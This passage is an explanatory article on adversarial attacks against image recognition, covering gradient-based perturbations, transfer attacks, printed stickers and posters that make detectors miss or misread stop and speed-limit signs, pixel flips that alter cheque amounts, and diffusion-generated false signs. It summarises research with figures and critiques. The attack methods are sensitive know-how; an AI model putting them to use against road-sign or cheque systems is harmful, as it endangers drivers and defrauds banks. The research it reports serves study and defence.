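# Fooling image recognition with altered and generated images: misread stop signs and cheque amounts

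## How machines read signs and cheques, and how an image can mislead them

Image recognition software turns a picture into a label, a number or a list of objects. Cars use it to detect and read road signs by camera, a function called traffic sign recognition. Banks use it to read the amount on a cheque that a customer has photographed with a phone. The software is mostly a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled examples, not from rules a programmer wrote.

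These models get most ordinary pictures right, but people can make pictures that the models get wrong. An adversarial example is an input that someone makes or alters on purpose so that a machine-learning model misreads it. A person looking at the same picture often notices nothing, or notices some odd marks but still reads the sign correctly. The idea predates the networks that made it famous. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the earliest cases to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004.

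### Classifiers and detectors

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of each of its 1,024 pixels. A classifier is a model that assigns one label to the whole list, which it processes in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results on. The last layer produces a score for each possible label. A final step rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier chooses the label with the highest probability. Researchers often use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs of 43 kinds of sign, so a classifier trained on it produces 43 probabilities. It labels any image as one of those 43 signs, even a photograph of a cat.

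A training program sets the model's weights. It runs the model on thousands of labelled pictures, measures how far the probabilities are from the right answers (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After training, the weights stay fixed.

Every possible 32-by-32 image corresponds to a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label. A decision boundary is the surface between two regions, where the two highest scores tie. The attacker tries to move a picture of a stop sign across a boundary while keeping it close enough to the original that a person still sees a stop sign.

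A car's camera captures a whole street rather than a neatly cropped sign, so the car needs a detector, a model that finds objects in a scene and labels each one. A typical detector considers many boxes at different places and sizes, scores each box for what it might contain, and keeps the boxes that score above a threshold. A detector is harder to attack than a classifier because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, the attack has to defeat the classification in many boxes of different scales at once. A detector can also go wrong in more ways, since besides mislabelling a sign it can miss the sign or report one where there is none. Much of the early research tested classifiers on ready-cropped signs, and a success rate from such a test does not carry over to a detector in a moving car.

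Cheque software is closer to the plain classifier. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) describes it as converting the scan to pure black and white (binarisation) and running two classifiers, one on the amount in figures and one on the amount in words.

### Why a chosen change works and random noise does not

The simplest kind of image classifier has one layer and two labels, such as "stop" and "yield". It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. A positive total means "stop" and a negative one means "yield". Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a stop sign gives a total of +0.5.

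An attacker who has the weights can darken every pixel whose weight is positive by 0.01, and brighten every pixel whose weight is negative by the same amount. No pixel moves by more than one per cent of the range from black to white, which is very hard to see. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But there are 10,000 of them and they all push the same way:

$$0.5 - 10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = -0.5$$

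The classifier's label is now "yield".

If a coin flip instead decides whether each pixel is brightened or darkened by 0.01, each push on the score is as large as before, but about half go up and half go down, so they nearly cancel. The remainder has a typical size of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, so the score ends up near 0.49 or 0.51 and the label stays "stop". The noise would have to shift every pixel by 0.5, half the distance from black to white, to have even a one-in-six chance of flipping the label.

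The effect of a chosen change grows with the number of pixels, while the effect of a random change grows only with the square root of that number. The attacker's advantage over chance is a factor of 100 in this example and would be 1,000 with a million pixels.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range in the worst direction for the classifier. The change is large and plainly visible, but they argue that people can still read the digits easily because the images are nearly black and white to begin with.

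A deep network has many layers, and no single weight reveals which way to push a pixel. The gradient does. It is a list with one number per pixel, stating how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, and the same procedure that computers use in training calculates it cheaply. Goodfellow and colleagues' recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

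Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the weights and *J* the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, and *ε* is the size of the step. A step of 0.007, roughly the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large photo classifier, gave to a picture.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had reported the effect in deep networks a year earlier. It coined the term "adversarial examples" and framed the search for them as an optimisation problem, which is to find the smallest change *r* to an image *x* that makes the classifier give *x* + *r* a label of the attacker's choice, while keeping every pixel between black and white. Chosen changes with a typical size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to 0%. Random noise with a typical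 size of 1, some sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable to people, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

Researchers have not fully settled why deep networks behave like this, but an attacker can fool the networks without knowing the reason. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the networks being largely linear. Vassilev and colleagues cite a later explanation, in which models rely on statistical features of images that do not match what people perceive.

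### White-box, black-box and transfer attacks

An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate a gradient. An attack made with full knowledge of the target model is called a white-box attack. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, but Vassilev and colleagues give the main reason for studying these attacks, which is that they test a system against the worst case. A black-box attack is made without knowledge of the model's internals. The attacker may still be able to send pictures to the model and see either a full set of scores or only the winning label. Scores are much more useful, because the attacker can alter a pixel, see how the score changes and keep the alterations that help.

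The third option is a transfer attack, a black-box attack in which the attacker designs the image on a substitute (or surrogate) model and then tries it on the real target. It works because different models often make the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues measured this for two small networks with different numbers of units. They found that 20.3% of the adversarial examples made for the larger network also fooled the smaller one, and 6.6% of those made for the smaller network fooled the larger one. Random noise fooled neither network, even when it was stronger than the adversarial changes.

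Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned the observation into a method that needs only labels from the target. The attacker collects a few pictures, has the target label them and trains a substitute model on those labels. A program then makes new pictures by shifting each old one in a direction that changes the substitute's output quickly, where more information about the target's boundaries is useful. The target labels the new pictures, the attacker retrains the substitute, and the collection doubles with every round.

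In one run, the team started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. Six rounds expanded the collection to 6,400 pictures, and the substitute trained on them read only 67% of test digits correctly. Even so, 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled the target, a classifier that the company MetaMind ran on its own servers. A substitute that misreads many digits can evidently still have boundaries in roughly the same places as the target's.

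The same paper tied this research to road signs. It opens with two pictures of a stop sign that look alike to a person, but the team's network labels the second one "yield". In the full experiment on German signs, 64.24% to 69.03% of the altered images fooled the target, depending on the substitute. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey, credits the team with the first black-box attack on a traffic sign classifier.

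Those rates count any wrong label, not just "stop" misread as "yield". The researchers attacked a network they had trained themselves on 32-by-32-pixel crops, and the attack was entirely digital. To use it on a road, someone would have to get the altered pixels into the image inside the car, and Papernot and colleagues could only suggest that stickers or paint on the sign might do it.

### Getting past the camera

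Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, used an office printer and a phone to test whether such changes survive a camera, which was then an open question. They printed clean and altered photographs, took pictures of the sheets by hand in normal indoor light, cropped them automatically and gave the crops to Inception v3, a classifier for everyday photographs. They used a white-box attack and tested each method on 102 randomly chosen images. The table gives their results where no pixel value could change by more than 16 steps out of 255.

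| Method | Correct, altered file | Correct, photo of altered print | Correct, photo of clean print | Attacks that the camera undid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on the digital image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues believe this is because the iterative methods find subtle patterns that depend on exact pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy, while the cruder one-step pattern survives. They did not try to allow for the camera, so they regard their figures as a lower bound. They also showed some of the printouts to a phone app that ran a different model and saw its labels change, but did not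 measure how often this happened.

The conditions were kind to the attacker: flat paper, with the camera pointing more or less straight at it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, note that standard adversarial examples often stop working after minor changes of angle or viewpoint. Their remedy, expectation over transformation, is to put the camera inside the optimisation. The attacker no longer looks for an image that fools the model in one exact view. The search is for an image that fools it on average over many views:

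$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*} \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\big]$$

*T* is a collection of transformations that the attacker chooses, such as rotations, changes of distance, brighter or dimmer light and camera noise, and *t* is one random draw from it. 𝔼 is the average over such draws. *P* is the probability that the model gives the attacker's label *y*\* to the transformed image. The second term penalises visible changes. In it, *d* measures the visible difference between the altered and original image in the same view, and *λ* sets how heavily that difference counts. At each step, the program draws a fresh batch of random views, calculates the gradient through all of them, and moves the image slightly in the average direction.

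Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs so that a classifier would give each one a chosen wrong label, even after rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaling between 0.9 and 1.4 times, shifts, noise and small changes of brightness. Over 1,000 random views of each photograph, the classifier gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times while moving around it. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 of the photographs, something else wrong in 16, and "turtle" in 2. It labelled a baseball meant to pass as an espresso "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs.

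The method does not cover views outside *T*, and a wider *T* generally requires a more visible change. This matters for roads because viewing distances vary much more there than they did for the turtle, which was designed for camera distances between 2.5 and 3.0 units. A sign appears to grow tenfold as a car approaches from 50 metres to 5 metres away.

### Altering an image and generating a new one

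All of these attacks optimise changes to an existing image or object. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) proposed generating the misleading image from scratch instead. In their example, an attacker who can put stickers on a stop sign could also replace it with a specially manufactured one. The new sign could be smaller or have different lettering, so long as people still take it for a stop sign.

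The difficulty is to produce fresh images that people will recognise, and for this Song and colleagues used a generative model, a model that produces new images. Theirs was a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design that *Game of GANs* (2021) dates to 2014. A GAN consists of two networks in competition. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives both real images and the generator's output and has to tell them apart. Training improves each against the other until the generator's images are hard to distinguish from real ones. ("Adversarial" here refers to this contest. A GAN's images are not adversarial examples unless someone selects them to be.)

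After training the generator, Song and colleagues searched for random inputs that made it produce an image of, say, a 3 that the target classifier would read as something else. This method can also involve optimisation, but it adjusts the generator's inputs instead of individual pixels. During the search, a second classifier checked that the image still looked like a 3. Afterwards, five people labelled each image, and the majority decided its label.

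In one test, Song and colleagues attacked a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that changes of at most 0.1 per pixel could fool it on no more than 5.8% of digits. They generated digits that the classifier misread, and people recognised 88.8% of these as the intended digit. As they note, the guarantee still holds because it covers only small changes to existing images. They ran their experiments on digits and faces, and discussed the manufactured stop sign only as a thought experiment.

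Diffusion models have since overtaken GANs in realism, according to *FouriScale* (2024). A diffusion model is a generative model that makes an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In training, a program repeatedly adds a little random noise to real pictures until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse the process. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) added a way to steer the steps with a text prompt and ran them on a compressed version of the image, which saves a great deal of computing. Someone who wants a picture of an odd-looking stop sign can therefore ask for it in words, without the target model's weights or gradients, but must then test whether it fools a model.

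The best-known cases are older and involved no generative model. According to Athalye and colleagues, the 2017 sticker attack on stop signs optimised its markings over a fixed set of photographs. Balkanski and colleagues also used a search to make bank software read a cheque for 401 dollars as one for 701. They flipped single pixels between black and white, choosing each by its effect on the classifier's scores.

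## Stickers and posters on stop signs, and the dispute over what they proved

In 2017, researchers from several American universities stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a neural network read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Their paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), called the method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. Another group soon objected that they had tested the wrong kind of network, and the dispute led to stronger attacks over the next five years.

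### How RP2 designs a sign

The attacker in this study can change only the sign, not the car's electronics. This is harder than a digital attack because the background shifts as a car approaches, so the pattern has to stay on the sign itself. A printer also cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show.

RP2 is a white-box attack, which means the attacker needs to know the model's internals. Eykholt and colleagues argue that someone could reverse-engineer a close copy of a car's model, but they did not try it.

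RP2 searches for the pattern *δ* that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\;\; \lambda\,\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)$$

The last term makes the pattern fool the classifier. Each *x*ᵢ is an image of the sign from a collection *X*ⱽ, *f* is the classifier, and the loss *J* is small when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label *y*\*. *T*ᵢ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in each image. The average over images resembles expectation over transformation, the technique behind the 3D-printed turtle. Eykholt and colleagues thought simulated views might miss physical effects, so they also used real photographs of the sign taken from various distances and angles and in different light.

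*M*ₓ is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the image. Multiplying the pattern by the mask erases everything outside the permitted areas, and *λ* sets how heavily the search penalises the size of the remaining pattern. The team first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, so the changes gathered where the classifier was most sensitive. The team then placed the mask over those areas and shaped it like graffiti, which people expect to see on road signs and mostly ignore.

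NPS is the non-printability score. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances between that colour and all the colours the printer can produce. The score is the sum of these products. A colour the printer can match exactly contributes zero, so the search favours printable colours.

### What the RP2 tests measured

The team tested posters and stickers. The poster was a full-size print of a stop sign with a subtle pattern across its surface, made to cover the real sign. The stickers covered only parts of a real sign and formed either the words "LOVE" and "HATE" or black and white blocks.

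The team attacked two classifiers it had built. LISA-CNN was trained to recognise the 17 most common signs in a collection of US road signs and classified 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on the German benchmark with US stop signs swapped in, classified 95.7% correctly. In the stationary test, the team photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. In the drive-by test, they filmed with a phone from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 mph, then classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label and had classified an unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions.

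| Alteration | Classifier | Chosen label | Success, stationary photos | Success, drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

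With only 15 photographs per sign, each photograph accounts for almost seven percentage points. Some of the successes were also narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with black and white stickers a 37% probability of being a 45 mph speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign. The poster's margins were much wider.

In both tests, the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand before they gave it to the classifier, so the software never had to find the sign in a street scene. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) pointed out that making a car miss a stop sign this way takes much more skill than putting a bag over the sign.

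### The objection: a car needs a detector

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that software that labels closely cropped road signs has little use, because a car has to find the sign first. They therefore ran two widely used pretrained detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's own pictures and videos. YOLO predicts boxes and labels for the whole image in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region.

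Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the pictures the RP2 team published. In the videos they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones, whether the alteration was a poster or stickers. The RP2 team then supplied full-resolution videos, and the detectors also performed well on those. They missed some small, distant signs, and YOLO did so more often. Lu and colleagues gave no percentages and said the effects were so strong that significance tests would be pointless.

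They also explained why they expected detectors to be harder to fool. Cropping by hand puts the sign in the same place and at the same size in every image, which removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, seldom accurately, so the pattern would have to work while shifted and rescaled within the box. The RP2 classifiers also took images only 32 pixels square, in which an attacker may need to change fewer pixels. YOLO takes larger images and uses both the sign and its surroundings.

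The experiment shows that the RP2 signs did not fool these two detectors. It is weaker evidence about detectors in general, because Eykholt and colleagues had designed the signs for other models. Running them on YOLO was in effect a transfer attack, and its failure does not show what an attacker with access to YOLO's weights could do. Lu and colleagues said that detectors might not be immune, and claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical object that fooled one.

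Eykholt and colleagues later retested their black and white stickers with random crops that included most or all of the sign. LISA-CNN still gave the attackers' chosen label 70% of the time and a wrong label of any kind 90% of the time. For GTSRB-CNN the rates were 60% and 100%. Random cropping weakened the attack but did not defeat it, which suggests that hand cropping only partly explains why the signs failed against detectors.

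### Both sides fool a detector

Two months after the objection, three of the four people who wrote it published their own attack. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) used frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching a stop sign to design patterns that lowered Faster R-CNN's score for "stop sign". Tiny changes fooled the detector on a single image, but a pattern had to alter the sign heavily to work throughout an approach.

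Even patterns that worked digitally could fail on the road. Lu and colleagues made three patterns that reliably fooled the Faster R-CNN detector when inserted digitally into videos. They then printed the patterns, stuck them on a real sign and drove past. Two of them fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which was much more extreme, worked better, but they noted that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped.

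In the same month, the RP2 team announced in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) that stickers could fool YOLO, but held back the algorithm. The full account came in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), which adapted RP2 to YOLO v2, again with full knowledge of the model. The paper concentrated on a hiding attack, an alteration that stops a system from detecting a real sign.

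YOLO v2 divides the image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, so an attacker has to keep all 1,805 boxes from detecting the sign rather than change a single answer. The team's new loss was the highest stop-sign probability in any box, and the program lowered it until no box passed the detection threshold. The first patterns failed when the sign moved to a different part of the image, a problem much like the one Lu and colleagues had predicted. The team solved this by placing and rotating the sign at random during the search. They also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, because smoother patterns worked from farther away.

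Eykholt and colleagues filmed each sign starting from 30 feet (9 metres) away until it left the camera's view. YOLO v2 missed the poster in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors, and the sign with stickers in 85.0% indoors and 63.5% outdoors. To test whether the attacks transferred to another detector, they ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which missed the poster in 40.2% of the outdoor frames and the sign with stickers in 18.9%. They also tried an appearing attack, which makes a system detect a sign where there is none. Stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLO v2 report stop signs from within 10 feet in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

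Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) had meanwhile attacked the detector Faster R-CNN in *ShapeShifter*, also with full knowledge of the model. Faster R-CNN can propose many overlapping regions for one sign, so their method tries to change the labels of all of them at once, averaging over random sizes, positions and backgrounds. They altered only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white letters.

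The attack had to be conspicuous to work. In 15 indoor photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet away, the detector labelled a strongly altered sign "person" in 87% of cases. With a fainter version of the pattern, the rate fell to 13%.

Chen and colleagues then drove towards three of the strongly altered signs in a parking lot at 5 to 15 mph, starting about 200 feet (61 metres) away. An ordinary stop sign stood beside each altered one as a control, and the detector found it in every frame. Across the three drives, the detector recognised the altered sign as a stop sign in one of 1,217 frames. In most frames it detected nothing where the altered sign stood, which for a car would be as bad as a wrong label.

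This was almost completely successful against one known model, but the signs transferred poorly to other models. Chen and colleagues gave the indoor photographs to seven other detectors. Six of them found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the sign made without a target label. The "person" sign did better, with three of the seven detectors finding a stop sign in no more than four photographs. Chen and colleagues also doubted that a safety-critical system would use an off-the-shelf detector trained to recognise objects such as sports balls.

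### Attacks from a useful distance

A car travelling at 30 mph covers 30 feet in about seven-tenths of a second. If a hiding attack has been tested only from 30 feet, the car may have detected the sign long before it got that close. In *Seeing isn't Believing* (SIB), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) cite a braking distance of 20 metres for a car at 60 km/h on a dry road. They set out to fool detectors from up to 25 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees.

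SIB was also a white-box attack, on YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. It hid a stop sign with stickers that covered 20% to 25% of the sign's surface, and it changed the search for a sticker pattern in two main ways. Earlier methods mostly adjusted the pattern until the detector's final output was wrong, while SIB also pushed the values in the network's middle layers away from those that an ordinary stop sign produces. It also placed the simulated sign in realistic surroundings, on a pole and outdoors, because detectors partly rely on context.

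The surroundings mattered more. With the camera facing the sign at 5 to 25 metres, realistic scenes raised the share of frames in which YOLO v3 missed it from 31% to 53%. The middle-layer change raised it to 60%. Outdoors, adding a pole alone reduced the share of frames in which the detector missed an altered sign from 76.6% to 53%. A laboratory test with a loose sign against an office wall can therefore make a hiding attack look stronger than it is.

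Zhao and colleagues also designed an appearing attack, a poster with two nested patterns, one for long range and one for short range. The hiding attack worked best from far away, where the detector has less detail to go on, while the appearing attack worked best close up, where the camera could pick up the pattern clearly. On a cloudy day, the poster fooled YOLO v3 in over 98% of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

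For the road test, the researchers mounted a phone in a car, drove towards the signs from 25 metres, and ran the recordings through a detector. The test did not involve the car's own software. At 30 km/h on a straight road, the hiding attack worked in 72% of frames and the appearing attack in 76%.

How well the hiding attack transferred depended heavily on the surrogate model. Stickers designed on Faster R-CNN fooled four other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, while the outdoor rates for stickers designed on YOLO v3 were mostly below 20%. A detector could also resist one attack but be vulnerable to the other. Mask R-CNN missed the YOLO v3 hiding sign in only 9% of outdoor frames but detected the false sign as a stop sign in 56.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it had become very sensitive to stop signs, which makes real ones hard to hide and false detections easier to cause.

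Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (FTE), extended the range to 30 metres and tested in sun, under cloud and at night. They attacked a YOLO v5 detector that they had trained on traffic signs, so they had full knowledge of it. They simulated changes of view and added blur and loss of resolution to imitate a camera in a moving car. They used a 40 km/h speed limit sign because the car they planned to test could recognise only speed limits.

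From a vehicle moving at 20 to 30 km/h in sunshine, the hiding attack worked in 96.48% of frames. The detector read an altered 40 sign as a 60 sign in 92.87% of the frames where it read an ordinary 40 sign correctly. A false sign, made to be read as a limit of 5, worked in 60.48%. In the more detailed tests, success depended heavily on conditions. At night, reflections from direct lighting could wash out the pattern, and the false sign and the switch from 40 to 60 nearly always failed within 10 metres.

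Jia and colleagues then ran their signs on four other detectors. The hiding attack worked in 71% to 98% of frames. The switch from 40 to 60 worked in 58.62% of frames on Faster R-CNN, 2.03% on RetinaNet and none on CenterNet. They say the switch is harder because hiding a sign only requires destroying its features, while producing a chosen wrong label also requires imitating those of another sign. One reservation about the high hiding rates is that all five detectors had learned from the same pictures, and an attacker would not normally know which pictures a carmaker had used.

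### What was known by 2022

The table compares the hiding attacks outdoors. The conditions and success criteria differ too much for a strict ranking.

| Attack | Model known to the attacker | Tested from | Frames in which it worked | Transfer to other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers | YOLO v2 | 9 m | 63.5% | 18.9% of frames |
| Chen and colleagues, whole sign | Faster R-CNN | about 61 m | over 99% | poor for most models (indoor photos) |
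| Zhao and colleagues, stickers | YOLO v3, Faster R-CNN | 25 m | 60–75%, road test | mostly under 20% from YOLO v3, 58–78% from Faster R-CNN |
| Jia and colleagues, altered 40 sign | YOLO v5 | 30 m | 96.5%, road test | 71–98% of frames |

By then it was clear that someone with full knowledge of a detector could make a printed sign that fools it for most of a car's approach. Lu and colleagues had been right about the original RP2 signs, but their conclusion, which their title qualified with "currently", was soon out of date.

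It was much less clear how a car would respond to a misread frame. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers the last 25 metres to a sign in three seconds, or 90 frames at 30 frames a second. If a hiding attack works in 72% of those frames, the detector still finds the sign in about 25. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that a car would act on the result from the majority of frames, in which case the attack succeeds. A car that acts on a single confident detection would still respond to the sign. None of these studies established which method the cars on the road used.

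Hardly anyone had tested a real car's sign recognition. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs had consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. Jia and colleagues drove an unnamed 2021 model past two 40 speed-limit signs, one altered so that the car would miss it and the other so that the car would misread it. The dashboard did not display the 40 limit in either case, but Jia and colleagues did not report the number of trials or a success rate.

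Most cars on sale had never been tested this way. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 offered camera-based sign recognition. They tested RP2, SIB and FTE on production models, and found no earlier test of RP2 or SIB on a commercial car.

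## False signs made with text-to-image models

Zhao, Jia and their colleagues made false signs that fooled detectors but looked strange to people, because their programs chose the pixels for their effect on a detector. A generative model can make such images look more ordinary, and researchers first tried this with GANs. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator to produce a small change for any picture. Training favoured changes that a discriminator could not detect and that made the target classifier give a wrong label. The trained generator made 1,000 adversarial examples in less than a hundredth of a second, while optimising each picture separately took more than three hours. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, used a GAN to turn simple drawings into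 patches that look like the scrawls common on traffic signs. They tried four printed patches on a real 20 speed-limit sign. In photographs taken from 1 to 5 metres away, a classifier's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 17.2%. *PhysGAN* (2020) altered a roadside advertising sign so subtly that people could not tell it from the original. These methods all change an existing picture. Song and colleagues generated whole images, but only of digits and faces.

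### Stop signs without a stop sign's features

Text-to-image models made false signs much easier to produce, because an attacker can describe a picture in words and the model makes it in a few seconds. Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, asked diffusion models for odd-looking stop signs and found that detectors often still reported a stop sign. They call this appearing attack the Natural Denoising Diffusion (NDD) attack, "natural" because nobody optimises the picture against a detector.

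To measure the effect, the team listed four features that people use to recognise a stop sign: its shape, colour, text and pattern. Every prompt kept the words "stop sign" but could change any of these features, for example by asking for a blue sign, a square one, or one with "hello" on it. Each feature was either normal or changed, which gave 16 combinations, and the team generated 50 images for each. They did this with three diffusion models (DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF), and also made sets of fire hydrants and horses.

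They then ran the images through five detectors trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. An image counted as a detection if the detector reported at least one stop sign with a score of 0.5 or more. The table gives the average over the five detectors, except for the last column, which comes from a survey in which people looked at some of the DeepFloyd IF images.

| Feature the prompt changed | DALL-E 2, detected | Stable Diffusion 2, detected | DeepFloyd IF, detected | DeepFloyd IF, people who saw a stop sign |
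|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 74% | 98% | 56% |
| Shape | 86% | 37% | 66% | 19% |
| Colour | 87% | 67% | 88% | 11% |
| Text | 82% | 68% | 88% | 7% |
| Pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% | 25% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% | 8% |

Changing one feature usually made little difference to the detectors. Such an image still has the other three features, and it is reasonable to call a blue octagon with "STOP" on it a stop sign. Detections in the bottom row, where all four features were changed, are harder to defend, but how often they occurred depends heavily on the detector. YOLO v3 found a stop sign in 60% of the DeepFloyd IF images in that row, while YOLO v5 found none.

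Sato and colleagues also tested BigSleep, an older generator that steers a GAN with a text prompt. The detectors reported a stop sign in only 7.5% of its images, and the team concludes that the weakness was slight with earlier models and became severe with diffusion models. Their figures support this for only two of the three diffusion models, since the rate for DALL-E 2 was 6%. BigSleep also represents GANs poorly, because when the team asked it for an ordinary stop sign, only 4% of people saw one in the result.

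A simpler explanation for some of the detections is that "stop sign" is the only road sign among COCO's 80 labels. A detector trained on COCO can leave a coloured plate on a pole unlabelled, but it has no better label for one. Running the same detectors on photographs of other real signs, such as square blue parking signs, would show how often they mistake those for stop signs. Sato and colleagues don't describe such a comparison.

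### How many people were fooled

The attack needs images that machines recognise as stop signs but people do not, because an image that both recognise is just a picture of a stop sign. The team's main claim is that detectors found a stop sign in 88% of the images with altered text, while 93% of people did not.

The 93% comes from a survey that asked 82 people in the United States whether the object was in the picture, yes or no. They saw three images for each prompt, chosen from those that had fooled at least one detector. Only 7% answered yes for the stop signs with altered text. For photographs of real objects, 65% answered yes for stop signs, compared with 82% for horses and 88% for fire hydrants. The low figure for real stop signs casts some doubt on the survey, because it is unlikely that a third of American adults cannot recognise one.

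The wording of the question probably explains it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) reused the question in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, and they quote it as asking whether there is "a real" sign of that type in the image. The original questionnaire was also titled "AI Images' Realism Survey". Someone who saw a stop sign but thought the picture looked fake could reasonably have answered no.

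The fairest baseline is the ordinary stop sign that DeepFloyd IF generated from a prompt that requested no alterations. For that image, 44% of people said no. Altering the text raised the figure to 93%, so the alteration accounts for about 49 percentage points. That is a large effect, and changing all four features at once had no larger effect than changing the text alone. But the survey does not show that 93% of drivers would fail to see a stop sign.

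The two figures in the headline also come from different sets of images. The 88% is an average over all 50 images with altered text, while the 93% covers three images that the team chose because they had fooled a detector.

### Non-robust features

Sato and colleagues explain the attack with non-robust features, a concept from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). A non-robust feature is a pattern in the pixels that helps predict the label but means nothing to a person. A neural network trained only to get labels right will use such patterns along with shapes and colours. On this view, an ordinary adversarial example changes the non-robust features and leaves the visible ones alone. In the NDD attack, the prompt removes the visible features, but the diffusion model still adds the non-robust ones because it has learned what pictures labelled "stop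 sign" have in common.

To test this, the team trained two classifiers of the same design, one on ordinary crops of COCO photographs and the other on "robustified" versions of those crops, processed to leave mainly the features that people also use. If the explanation is right, the second classifier should be harder to fool, because it has had less chance to learn the invisible patterns.

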